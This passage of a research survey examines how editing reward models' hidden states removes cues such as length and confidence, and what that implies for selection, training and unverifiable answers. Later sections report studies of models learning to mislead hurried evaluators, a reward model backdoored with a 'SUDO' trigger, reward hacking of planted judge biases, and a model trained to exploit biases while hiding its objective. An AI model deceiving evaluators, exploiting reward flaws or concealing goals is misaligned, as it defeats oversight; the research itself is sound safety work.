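Even when nothing compensates for an edit, it may have removed only part of the cue. One check is to train a classifier on the edited hidden states and see whether it can still separate verbose answers from concise ones. But if the edit fully removes the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, a linear classifier trained on the pairs used to compute that difference cannot separate them, however much information about length remains. The two averages are now equal on those pairs, so the best linear classifier under the usual logistic loss gives every answer the same prediction.

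The second classifier is informative only if it uses new pairs or is nonlinear. Suppose concise answers have the edited states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while verbose ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear classifier can't separate them, but multiplying the two numbers separates them perfectly. A linear reward head can't use that pattern, but later layers could, so a nonlinear classifier is important for edits made earlier in the network.

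The iterative null-space tests by Fein and colleagues avoid this problem because they remove the direction that the first classifier found, not the difference between the averages. The table compares their results for length with the accuracy gap between verbose and concise correct solutions before and after the separate length edit. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Reward model | First classifier's AUC | Second classifier's AUC | Accuracy gap, before → after (points) |
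|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 | 0.608 | +34.2 → +0.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 | 0.509 | −25.0 → −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 | 0.587 | −7.5 → −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 | 0.655 | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 | 0.770 | −11.8 → −3.0 |

Skywork-Qwen-0.6B kept the most information about length, yet its accuracy gap shrank by about three quarters. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the second classifier did much worse, but most of the gap remained. The comparison is loose because the tests removed different directions, but it suggests that how easily a classifier can read a cue is a poor guide to how much the reward depends on it. A probe can help a researcher find what the edit missed, but only the cue gap on new matched pairs shows whether what remains still affects the reward.

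### Correctness lost along with the cue

An edit can also remove useful information along with the cue. Measuring the correctness gap, or how far the correct answer outscores the wrong one, catches this, but an average can hide the damage. Suppose a reward model ranks 100 pairs correctly, 80 with a gap of 3.0 and 20 harder ones with a gap of 0.2. An edit that subtracts 0.3 from every gap reduces the average from 2.44 to 2.14, only 12%. But the model now ranks the wrong answer first in all 20 hard pairs, so accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. Accuracy alone would miss an edit that shrinks every gap by the same proportion, because the rankings wouldn't change. Researchers should therefore report both measures, separately for easy and hard questions.

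The effects of several small edits can also add up. When Fein and colleagues removed the length, position, hedging and stated-confidence directions together, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 69.8% to 68.1% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and from 79.8% to 77.9% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The other three models lost 0.8 points or less. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the length edit alone had already lowered accuracy to 77.9%, so removing the other directions as well did not lower it further on this benchmark.

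### Random directions, doses and new prompts

Any edit disturbs the network a little, so a change in reward is stronger evidence if a random edit of the same size has no such effect. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues established this kind of check in *Amnesic Probing* (2021), a study of what a language model uses to make its predictions. They removed a property such as part of speech from the hidden states, measured how much the predictions changed, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They also found that how well a classifier could read a property didn't predict how much the model relied on it.

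For a reward model, removing the same number of random directions may be too easy a comparison. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 (0.016) with w and captures very little of the hidden state, so removing it hardly changes the reward. A fairer control moves each hidden state in a random direction by the same distance as the real edit. When applied in the middle of the network, this control measures how sensitive the later layers are to a disturbance of that size.

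Comparing a direction with random ones of the same size can show that it is special to the reward head, but not that its label is right. Nadaf's six concept directions have cosines with w of 0.245 to 0.340, roughly 16 to 22 times the typical random value, yet they include directions for both confidence and hedging, which are opposite properties. A harder comparison uses the same pairs but randomly swaps the verbose and concise labels before averaging, which gives a direction made from realistic differences between answers. Another uses the direction for a different cue, such as formality. If removing the formality direction closes the length gap as well as removing the length direction does, the researcher hasn't isolated length.

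Testing several doses helps distinguish a steady dependence from a reaction to extreme states. When the edit is to a linear head, each reward always changes linearly with dose, so the useful information is how the two gaps change relative to each other. For edits in earlier layers, the shape of the curve can also reveal thresholds like the one in Grant and colleagues' example.

Testing on new prompts matters because an edit can be harmless in one setting and change the outcome in another. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a number that represents context. The patched state gives the intended class while that number is below 0.75, then switches to an unrelated class, although ordinary inputs would not cause that switch at any value below 1. No test set can cover every context, but researchers can at least try another subject and another form of the cue. For example, they can build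 a hedging direction from one stock phrase and test it on "as far as I can tell" or "the evidence is mixed".

The main reward-model studies ran some of these controls, though none ran them all:

- Fein and colleagues tested new questions and a general benchmark, and varied the dose for stated confidence. They report no random-direction control.
- Nadaf used six steering doses but reports no random direction.
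- Sun and colleagues varied the number of features and the size and source of the data used to find them. Their main results lack a reconstruction-only baseline.
- Liu and colleagues tried twelve edit strengths and substituted an ordinary sparse autoencoder for their own encoder.
- Song and colleagues ran the clearest random control in the group, with randomly chosen features.

### Conclusions that each pattern permits

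The table applies when researchers measure both gaps on new matched pairs and the changes are larger than sampling error. "Falls" means a gap moves toward zero. The random control "moves" if size-matched random edits change the gaps by about as much as the real edit did, or change them when the real edit did not. For edits that use a sparse autoencoder, changes are measured from the reconstructed model with every feature left on.

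| Cue gap | Correctness gap | Random control | Conclusion permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | Still | The edited component carried at least part of the reward's dependence on the cue, and little that the model needed to judge correctness on these questions. |
| Falls | Falls | Still | The component affected both, or the edit shrank all differences in reward. If the ratio of the gaps is unchanged, shrinkage is the simpler explanation. |
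| Falls | Holds | Moves | The cue gap is sensitive to any disturbance of this size. The result isn't evidence about the chosen component. |
| Falls | Falls | Moves | The edit caused general damage, and the fall in the cue gap may be part of it. |
| Holds | Holds | Still | The test found no dependence through this component at this dose. The reward may still depend on the cue through another component, or a later one may have compensated. |
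| Holds | Falls | Still | The component helped the model judge correctness. The direction or feature probably has the wrong label, or mixes the cue with correctness. |
| Holds | Holds | Moves | The real edit disturbed the model less than the random one did. The researcher should check the sizes and the dose before drawing any conclusion. |
| Holds | Falls | Moves | The edit caused general damage and left the cue gap intact. It provides no evidence that the component carries correctness in particular. |

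## What happens when the edited reward is used for selection or training

When developers use the edited reward to pick among drafts or to train a language model, they search for answers that score highly, which promotes any feature that still raises the score. A fixed test set involves no such search, so a dependence on length that looks negligible on matched pairs can have a large effect during selection or training.

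Training shows this most clearly. Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number β sets the strength of that penalty. If p₀ is the starting model's probability of giving an answer, Lamparth and colleagues write the ideal result of training as

p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) × exp(r / β)

Suppose the starting model's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and an edit has left a bonus of 0.1 per 100 words. Two matched answers that differ by 50 words have a cue gap of only 0.05, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer one a 51% chance of winning. But if lengths follow a normal distribution and nothing else in the reward varies with length, training shifts the average length by

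bonus per word × variance / β = 0.001 × 2,500 / 0.02 = 125 words

The average answer grows from 200 words to 325. Lamparth and colleagues used this value of β in their experiment. Real training doesn't fully reach the ideal result, so the growth would probably be smaller.

Picking the best of several drafts is a milder form of search. If reward and length are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.10, the highest-scoring of 64 drafts will on average be about 0.23 standard deviations longer than a typical one. A large reward gap between correct and incorrect drafts helps only when the drafts differ in correctness. If all 64 are right or all are wrong, other properties determine which one wins.

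### Correlations within a prompt and across prompts

Selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one among those answers. Researchers often instead report a correlation pooled across answers to many prompts.

The correlation between length and reward, pooled across prompts, can be zero even when the longer answer gets the higher reward on every prompt. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 words to one prompt get rewards of 2.0 and 3.0, while answers of 300 and 400 words to another get 1.5 and 2.5. The longer answer scores 1.0 higher on both prompts, but the pooled correlation is zero. Adding 1.0 to both rewards on the second prompt would make the correlation positive without changing which answer scores higher on either prompt. Preference data can't determine such shifts, so a pooled correlation depends partly on arbitrary numbers.

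Fein and colleagues found this problem in Huang and colleagues' regression correction for length, which fits one trend across all prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. For the four newer reward models, the corrected rewards were higher for shorter answers on AlpacaEval and for longer ones on GSM8K. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the share of correct picks on GSM8K fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

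### Picking the best of 64 answers

Fein and colleagues also tested their own length edit this way. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest before and after the edit.

The direction used for AlpacaEval came from contrasting the two longest and two shortest answers to each of 293 AlpacaEval prompts, not from the padded maths solutions. It was then tested on 512 other prompts. For GSM8K, the edit was fitted on 512 questions and tested on another 807. The results therefore show that a direction works on new prompts of the same kind, but not that it transfers from maths to general instructions.

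The win rates in the table come from a language model that compared the edited reward model's picks with the original's, with a statistical adjustment for length. A rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval: within-prompt correlation | AlpacaEval: win rate of edited picks (%) | GSM8K: within-prompt correlation | GSM8K: correct picks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4 | 0.297 → −0.005 | 32.8 → 36.4 |
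| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2 | 0.030 → 0.001 | 71.5 → 71.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5 | 0.022 → −0.007 | 68.3 → 68.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7 | −0.005 → −0.008 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8 | −0.024 → −0.013 | 65.8 → 65.7 |

On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and four of the five reward models made slightly better picks. The fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, made significantly worse picks, even though the edit nearly eliminated its correlation. One possible reason is that the longest of 64 answers from a small model tend to ramble, so a mild penalty for length was useful. The direction came from answers that differed in content as well as length, so the edit may also have removed something else useful.

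On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the entire gain came from DeBERTa. The other four reward models changed by at most two questions out of 807. Length had hardly affected their choices before the edit, since their within-prompt correlations with length were between −0.024 and 0.030.

That is surprising, because these four models had penalised padded solutions on the matched GSM8K triplets. But a model asked only to solve the problem probably rarely writes solutions that long. A cue gap can therefore overstate or understate a cue's effect on selection, depending on how much the cue varies among the drafts.

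### Training on preferences from a clamped reward model

Shinoda and colleagues also trained language models with their neuron clamp in place. They used a reward model to score five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, labelling the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest as rejected. They then trained the language models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reinforcement-learning step.

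They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the difference in length between the two answers. When GRM supplied the preferences for Llama-3-8B, clamping its neurons raised this rate from 37.53% to 41.89%. The table also gives the benchmark's figures for average answer length before training and after training with each version of the reward.

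| Language model, reward model | Length-controlled win rate: original → clamped (%) | Length before training | Length, original reward | Length, clamped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 37.5 → 41.9 | 1,968 | 2,193 | 2,201 |
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 37.8 → 39.5 | 1,968 | 2,368 | 2,345 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 58.8 → 59.2 | 1,507 | 1,779 | 1,739 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 55.3 → 57.8 | 1,507 | 1,931 | 1,923 |

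Training with the original rewards made answers longer in all four cases. The clamp prevented at most 15% of that growth, and with Llama and GRM it prevented none. These results don't support the claim that the clamp removed a dependence on length.

They don't prove that a dependence survived, either. A reward with no length bonus could still make answers longer if longer answers were better, and GRM seemed to have little length bias to remove. But if the clamp had removed a substantial bonus, answers should have been noticeably shorter than with the original reward.

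Something other than length must explain the higher win rates. The clamp also covers four other cues, and changing even a few labels could affect training. The length-controlled win rate can't identify the cause because it only adjusts for length. For comparison, subtracting a fixed penalty per character from GRM's reward shortened Llama's answers to 1,571 characters and raised the length-controlled win rate to 44.49%, but lowered the ordinary win rate from 47.47% to 40.18%.

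### Selection and reinforcement learning with BiasReducer

Liu and colleagues tested their edit to the reward head in both selection and training. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the answers, and either the original or the edited Mistral-7B reward model scored them. They trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the resulting answers for quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

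They report that the edited reward reduced verbosity and sycophancy in both settings while quality stayed comparable. This result is more relevant than an accuracy gain on a benchmark that selects for short preferred answers, because a simple length penalty would not obviously reduce sycophancy.

Mistral-7B was also a favourable choice because, of the five reward models in the study, it had the lowest original accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict (20.3%) and gained the most from the edit (35.75 points). A reward model with weaker biases would have less to gain. The three ratings also leave out confidence, and a language model's rating of quality may miss a confident mistake. A policy (the language model trained with the reward) could therefore become less wordy and less flattering but more overconfident.

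### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of exchange reward bias substitution. An edit reduces the reward for one surface cue, and training then increases another cue without improving the answers. They define it in three steps:

1. Fit the reward as a weighted sum of cues such as length and confidence on a fixed set of test answers, which they call the audit data. The weight g on a cue is the reward's linear reliance on it.
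2. Subtract the weighted length term from the reward. The weight on length becomes zero on the audit data, and the other weights stay the same.
3. Compare the ideal policy for the original reward with the ideal policy for the edited one. Record the change in the average of every other spurious cue, and the change in true quality.

Passing an audit for length on the same data is therefore automatic. What happens in step 3 depends on the starting model. If the reward is linear and the properties of its answers follow a normal distribution, the formula for the ideal policy implies

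change in a property = −(g / β) × covariance of that property with length

where the covariance comes from the starting model's own answers. Suppose shorter answers tend to sound more confident. Removing a bonus for length then makes the trained policy's answers shorter and also more confident.

In an invented example, length, confidence and accuracy are measured in standard deviations, with g = 0.5 and β = 1. Removing the length bonus shortens the policy's answers by 0.5 standard deviations with each of the four starting models below, but the changes in confidence and accuracy differ between models.

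| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | Contaminated success |
| −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same reward model, edit and audit data, so the cue gap, the correctness gap and every benchmark score are also the same. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed only from audit data can always distinguish the four outcomes, even if it uses the true quality of every audit answer. The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common.

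A companion theorem states that researchers can tell the outcomes apart if they also measure true quality and all the other spurious cues in the policies' own answers. The theorem nearly restates the definitions, but it specifies which measurements to make. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none reported all of these measurements. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them. Another twelve improved quality under selection or training, but their evaluations did not track enough other cues to rule out an increase in one.

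### A length penalty that raised confidence

The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using the second-generation Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 units of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds. Between no penalty and the largest one:

- average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens;
- average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84;
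- accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%;
- the probability that a right answer came with higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65;
- accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and the tests found no significant change in sycophancy.

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. The 15-point loss of accuracy is serious, and an audit that measured only length would have missed it.

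The experiment provides less clear evidence about what happens when an edit removes an existing length bonus. Lamparth and colleagues chose the size of the penalty in advance rather than estimating it from the reward model's dependence on length. On the matched maths solutions, this reward model already tended to give padded solutions lower scores. The largest penalty may therefore have created a new bias against length, as in the earlier example of subtracting 0.01 per word.

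It is also unclear whether training exploited a reward for confidence. The formula above does not include the reward's weight on confidence, so confidence can rise simply because short answers leave out hedges. Accuracy could fall because they also leave out useful recall or reasoning. Repeating the training with the reward's dependence on confidence removed would help separate these explanations. If confidence still rose just as much, a reward for confidence would not be the cause.

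The evidence on agreement is weaker. Eight language models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the person were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty could favour endorsement. But sycophancy did not increase significantly in the GRPO experiment, so a correlation between two cues doesn't guarantee that penalising one in training will increase the other.

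### What a single-cue test predicts about a trained policy

If an edit closes the cue gap for length on new matched pairs, padding alone no longer raises the reward, at least for answers like those in the test. Training on the edited reward should then produce shorter answers than training on the original, if the original had a length bonus. The test doesn't predict whether answers will be shorter than they were before training, because the edited reward may still be higher for properties that come with length, such as thoroughness.

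It also does not predict confidence, agreement or accuracy. A developer can make a rough forecast by sampling answers from the starting model and measuring how these properties vary with length. The forecast will become less reliable as training moves the policy away from the starting model, because the relationships among the properties may change.

An edit that changes the scale of the reward can also give misleading results. In reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. The hedging edit that cut one Skywork model's average margin by about three quarters could therefore make a policy change less during training, much as a β four times as large would. The policy's answers might then become longer and more confident by a smaller amount only because the policy learned less from the reward.

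For a fair comparison, researchers would train one policy on the original reward and another on the edited reward, adjusting β so that both move equally far from the starting model. They would then compare the length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of the two policies' answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models from different families, because the same edit can succeed with one and fail with another.

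## What the tests can show about answers no evaluator can check

A developer could run all of these tests on maths and trivia, compare the trained policies, and still not know how the edited reward model scores a research-level proof or a forecast about a new law. The argument for this limit has four steps.

1. Researchers can measure the cue gap on any question, but the correctness gap only where they know the right answer.
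2. On the questions that researchers normally use, evaluators can also tell which answer is right. Being correct and seeming correct therefore nearly always coincide.
3. A reward model that tracks what evaluators would believe will pass the same tests as one that tracks the truth.
4. The two reward models differ only on questions that evaluators get wrong, and the tests contain few or none of those.

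Step 2 is the weakest because it only describes how researchers choose their questions, and they could choose differently. Experts can settle some questions that ordinary evaluators get wrong, and the most useful experiments would use those questions.

### Two reward models with identical test results

In an invented example, two reward models start with bonuses for length, confident tone and agreement with the user, and a researcher removes all three completely. The remaining rewards are

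truth model: r = 2t

belief model: r = 2e

where t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and e is 1 if a typical evaluator would believe the answer and 0 otherwise. There are 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and evaluators believe exactly one of the two.

| Questions | Number | Right answer's lead, truth model | Right answer's lead, belief model | Cue gaps, both models |
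|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 800 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Uncheckable, evaluators right | 120 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Uncheckable, evaluators wrong | 80 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |

The evaluators' 80 mistakes have nothing to do with the three cues. They might come from a made-up statistic that nobody has time to look up. (If a confident tone had caused the mistakes, the belief model could still have a cue gap for tone on the hard questions, and matched pairs there could reveal it.)

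The two models give identical rewards on the 800 checkable questions, so testing those rewards cannot favour one explanation over the other. Someone who thought the explanations equally likely before the tests should still think so afterwards.

Training doesn't favour the truth model either. If developers train only on the checkable questions, both models have an average Bradley-Terry loss of 0.127. If they also include evaluators' choices on the other 200 questions, the belief model's loss stays at 0.127 and the truth model's rises to 0.287.

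### What might differ inside

Suppose the final hidden state of both models is (t, e). The truth model's head has weights (2, 0) and the belief model's has (0, 2). A researcher who can read these weights will see that they differ, but can't tell from the labelled data which number is the truth, because t and e are equal on every checkable answer.

Removing the direction for correctness doesn't distinguish the truth model from the belief model either. On checkable questions, the average difference between right and wrong answers is (1, 1). Projecting this direction out changes the truth model's weights to (1, −1) and the belief model's to (−1, 1), and both correctness gaps fall from 2.0 to zero.

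A single question with a known answer that evaluators get wrong would distinguish the truth model from the belief model. On that question, the right answer has the state (1, 0) and the wrong one has (0, 1), so the right answer scores 2.0 higher than the wrong one in the truth model and 2.0 lower in the belief model. Testing a real network would require many such questions, because the score differences would be noisier.

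*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) recounts a similar problem that Christiano and colleagues described in 2021. They contrasted a "direct translator", which reports what a model internally represents, with a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. Their problem assumes that the model has the relevant knowledge, which a reward model may lack. If it cannot work out whether a proof is valid, its hidden state has no t for an edit to preserve.

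Training a classifier on the hidden states still requires known answers. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains an auditor to spot exploitative answers from a reward model's internal activations. The auditor's examples of genuine answers are preferred responses validated against ground-truth metrics for each task. On a task without such a metric, a developer would have to use an auditor trained on other tasks and hope it still works.

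### Why a null result rules out less

If a well-controlled ablation sharply reduces the cue gap, that is evidence that the reward depended on the cue, even for answers nobody can check. If the gap doesn't change, researchers can rule out only a dependence that runs through the components they edited, and only for the cues they tested.

The size of this asymmetry depends on how often the method detects a real dependence. Suppose it detects 30% of real dependences and raises a false alarm in 5% of other cases, and a researcher initially puts the chance of a dependence at 50%. A positive result raises that chance to 86%, while a null result lowers it only to 42%. If the method detected 95% of real dependences, a null result would lower it to 5%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for most of the interventions described here.

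A separate problem is that the tests cover only the cues someone thought to list. Fein and colleagues reported two biases, toward an answer's position and toward particular models' writing styles, that they believe nobody had described in reward models before. Any earlier audit for length, hedging and sycophancy would have missed both. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier editing methods also correct a bias that someone specified in advance, and their own method is limited to seven attributes.

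Researchers have begun to search for cues without a fixed list. He and colleagues used the results of their adding and removing tests to train the language models that propose explanations. For the FsfairX reward model, this raised the share of the best model's proposals that passed both tests from 32.3% to 48.4%. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for surface features that separate preferred answers from rejected ones. On the factuality part of RewardBench 2, it picked out Markdown headers. That search examined the benchmark's answers rather than a reward model, so it can suggest cues to test but cannot show that any reward depends on them.

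These searches make a null result more informative, but both can find only features that their methods can represent. An argument that is wrong because of one subtle false premise may share no surface features with other wrong arguments.

### From checkable answers to harder ones

Unlike comparing rewards, internal tests let researchers check whether a mechanism found on easy questions also operates when the reward model scores hard answers, even if no one knows which of those answers are right. This is possible because the mechanism consists of particular weights, and the model uses the same weights to score hard answers.

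Suppose switching off two length features removes 80% of the cue gap on school maths. A researcher can then make padded and concise versions of research-level proofs, confirm that the two features are active, and switch them off. If 80% of the cue gap disappears again, the same mechanism probably operates on proofs. If only 20% does, most of the length bonus on proofs comes from something other than these two features. The padding must not add errors, which is harder to guarantee in a proof that nobody can fully check.

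The same measurements are less informative about correctness. A component that separates right answers from wrong ones on school maths may also be active on hard proofs and contribute just as much reward there. In the two-model example, both t in the truth model and e in the belief model would do this.

The most encouraging evidence that a correctness signal can transfer comes from language models that answer questions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. They trained linear classifiers on the models' hidden states for the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

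The best classifier recovered 75% of the difference between the AUC for following Bob's mistakes (0.53 on average) and the AUC for following the truth (0.87 on average). So even when the models' output was wrong, they often represented the right answer in a form that a classifier trained on easy questions could detect.

The classifiers generalised best in the middle layers and less predictably in later ones. If reward models are similar, the final hidden state, which both Fein and colleagues and Liu and colleagues edit, may be a poor place to look for a signal that transfers.

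Mallen and colleagues also note that their training data leave it ambiguous what a classifier should learn. On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the answer the model will give are the same, so a classifier could have learned to predict either. The researchers found out which it had learned by testing it on Bob's questions, but they could do this only because they knew the right answers. Their models had also learned to make mistakes late, in a brief fine-tuning that tied the mistakes to a name. A reward model trained throughout on evaluators' mistakes might be less likely to represent the truth separately from those mistakes.

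They also tested a way to flag unusual processing without labelled examples of mistakes. They used the classifiers' outputs across all layers to measure each question's Mahalanobis distance from Alice's easy questions. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. A similar check could detect when a reward model processes hard answers differently from easy ones. But it would not flag the belief model, which processes every question the same way.

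### When features change meaning

A label that fits the texts used to examine a feature may not fit new texts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an interpretation can support a claim about bias only if it stays reliable outside the training distribution.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to produce answers with traits that, according to fictional documents, reward models overrate. One sparse-autoencoder feature was active where the trained model added unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. In the original Llama, the same feature was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms.

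This change is between two versions of a model, not between easy and hard answers in one version, so it only indirectly supports the worry about transfer. Still, an autoencoder trained on a base language model, like those used in SteerRM, may have feature labels that are no longer accurate after reward training. Repeating the ablation on matched pairs of hard answers would directly test its effect on a cue, without relying on the label.

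Answers no evaluator can check can also contain cues that the test answers lacked. A literature review has much more room for impressive but irrelevant citations than a short arithmetic solution does. A reward model could give such citations a large bonus that no test on arithmetic would detect. The work on reward bias substitution suggests that training may promote cues that were rare in the test answers.

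### What happened when evaluators were short of time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the gap between what is true and what people believe after ordinary training. They distinguished three rewards: actual correctness, the judgement of people with limited time, and the automatic score used in training.

The study used questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. RLHF barely improved correctness, but people approved the outputs more often. For question answering, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model trained for the task and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Some of the persuasive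 wrong answers included invented statistics or quotations.

Later work casts doubt on how far this finding applies to standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the passage questions never received the passage, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it. The code also cut the passages so short that the language model lacked the information to answer roughly 87% of the questions.

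When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, although the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They reran only the setting with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

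The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often well-built reward models favour convincing mistakes. It is a good example of a reward model that can't distinguish true answers from false ones because its input lacks the relevant information. Removing a tone or length direction from that model might have made its scores depend less on those features, but could not have supplied the missing facts about the story. Before looking for a truth signal inside a reward model, researchers should check that the prompt contains enough information for one to exist.

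### Planting a known dependence

Researchers can measure how often an intervention misses a real dependence by training a known one into a reward model and checking whether the intervention detects it. Yang and colleagues set up this kind of dependence by adding a stock phrase to preferred answers, but they used it to test a training method, not an intervention on a trained model.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes a more direct test. The test uses a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained with 10% poisoned examples, so that adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt reverses its preferences. The researchers took pairs that the model ranked correctly without the word but wrongly with it, then tried two edits in layer 12. The table shows how many of the reversed pairs each edit corrected.

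| Edit | Safety pairs corrected (%) | Truthfulness pairs corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a direction in the raw hidden state | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Suppressing sparse-autoencoder features | 95.1 | 95.5 |

Testing only the raw direction would have shown almost no effect, even though the dependence was certain to exist. This is the clearest demonstration so far that a null result from one intervention on a reward model can be wrong. The successful edit preserved the correct ranking on about 95% of the pairs without the trigger word.

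The test was not blind, because the researchers knew the trigger and chose the features by comparing answers with and without it. A single odd word is also much easier to isolate than a persuasive style. When they reversed preferences by paraphrasing the answers instead, suppressing features corrected only 35.4% of the safety pairs and 31.6% of the truthfulness pairs on the same model.

Training a policy can also miss a planted dependence. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added known biases, one at a time, to a reward based on language-model judges. The policy learned to exploit the biases toward certain words and toward self-praise on both datasets. It did not exploit a tone bias on one dataset or a format bias on the other, perhaps because it rarely produced those features initially. Both biases were still in the reward,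 and the policy might have learned to exploit them in a longer run.

Success on a planted case may not carry over to a natural one. Wen and colleagues tested a kind of probe that had detected flawed programs from a model deliberately given a backdoor, with an AUC of 99.3%. On their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than chance. The probe's direction came from just two short texts, so this is a poor test of probes in general.

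### Questions that experts can check

A better experiment would build on the two-model example. Researchers could train two reward models from the same language model on the same answers, one with labels from people who had enough time and expertise and the other with labels from people who didn't. The two sets of labels would agree on the easy questions. Another team would then receive the models in random order, with labels for the easy questions only, and try to work out which was which, using any method that works on the models' internals.

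QuALITY would be a reasonable place to start, because groups of three to five people without a time limit determined its correct answers. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people given three minutes misjudged 41% to 43% of the outputs before RLHF. A sample of 250 outputs would therefore contain about 100 that people in a hurry misjudge. Both reward models would need the full passage.

With 20 independently trained pairs, a team that guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A team that reached 15 would have shown that its method can detect something about truth and belief that the rewards on the easy questions don't reveal. Researchers could then test whether removing confidence, length or agreement makes the model trained on hurried labels rank the 100 disputed outputs more accurately.

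When Fein and colleagues chose datasets for measuring surface cues, they left out GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But the tests need questions like these, which specialists can answer and most evaluators can't. Even these questions cover only what experts know. Mallen and colleagues note the same limit in their own work, where they have no ground truth for measuring progress on questions that experts also struggle with.

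### Blind audits

Researchers who know which dependence they planted can choose a cue, layer and intervention strength that will reveal it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem with a blind audit at Anthropic, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One group trained a language model on synthetic documents describing 52 fictional reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal doing so. The model also began exploiting the other five.

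Four teams investigated without knowing any of this. The three with access to the model and its training data identified the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had only ordinary chat access, did not. The fastest team used sparse-autoencoder features, though Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search of the training data could have reached the same solution. The training documents stated the biases outright, which may have made the task unrealistically easy.

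The audited model was a policy that writes answers, not a reward model, so the study doesn't show that an auditor could find a hidden dependence in a reward model's scores. No published study appears to have run a comparable blind audit on a reward model, and Nadaf describes mechanistic evaluation of reward models as "almost non-existent". Such an audit would also differ because auditors couldn't question the model about its behaviour, as they can with a policy, since a reward model returns only a number.

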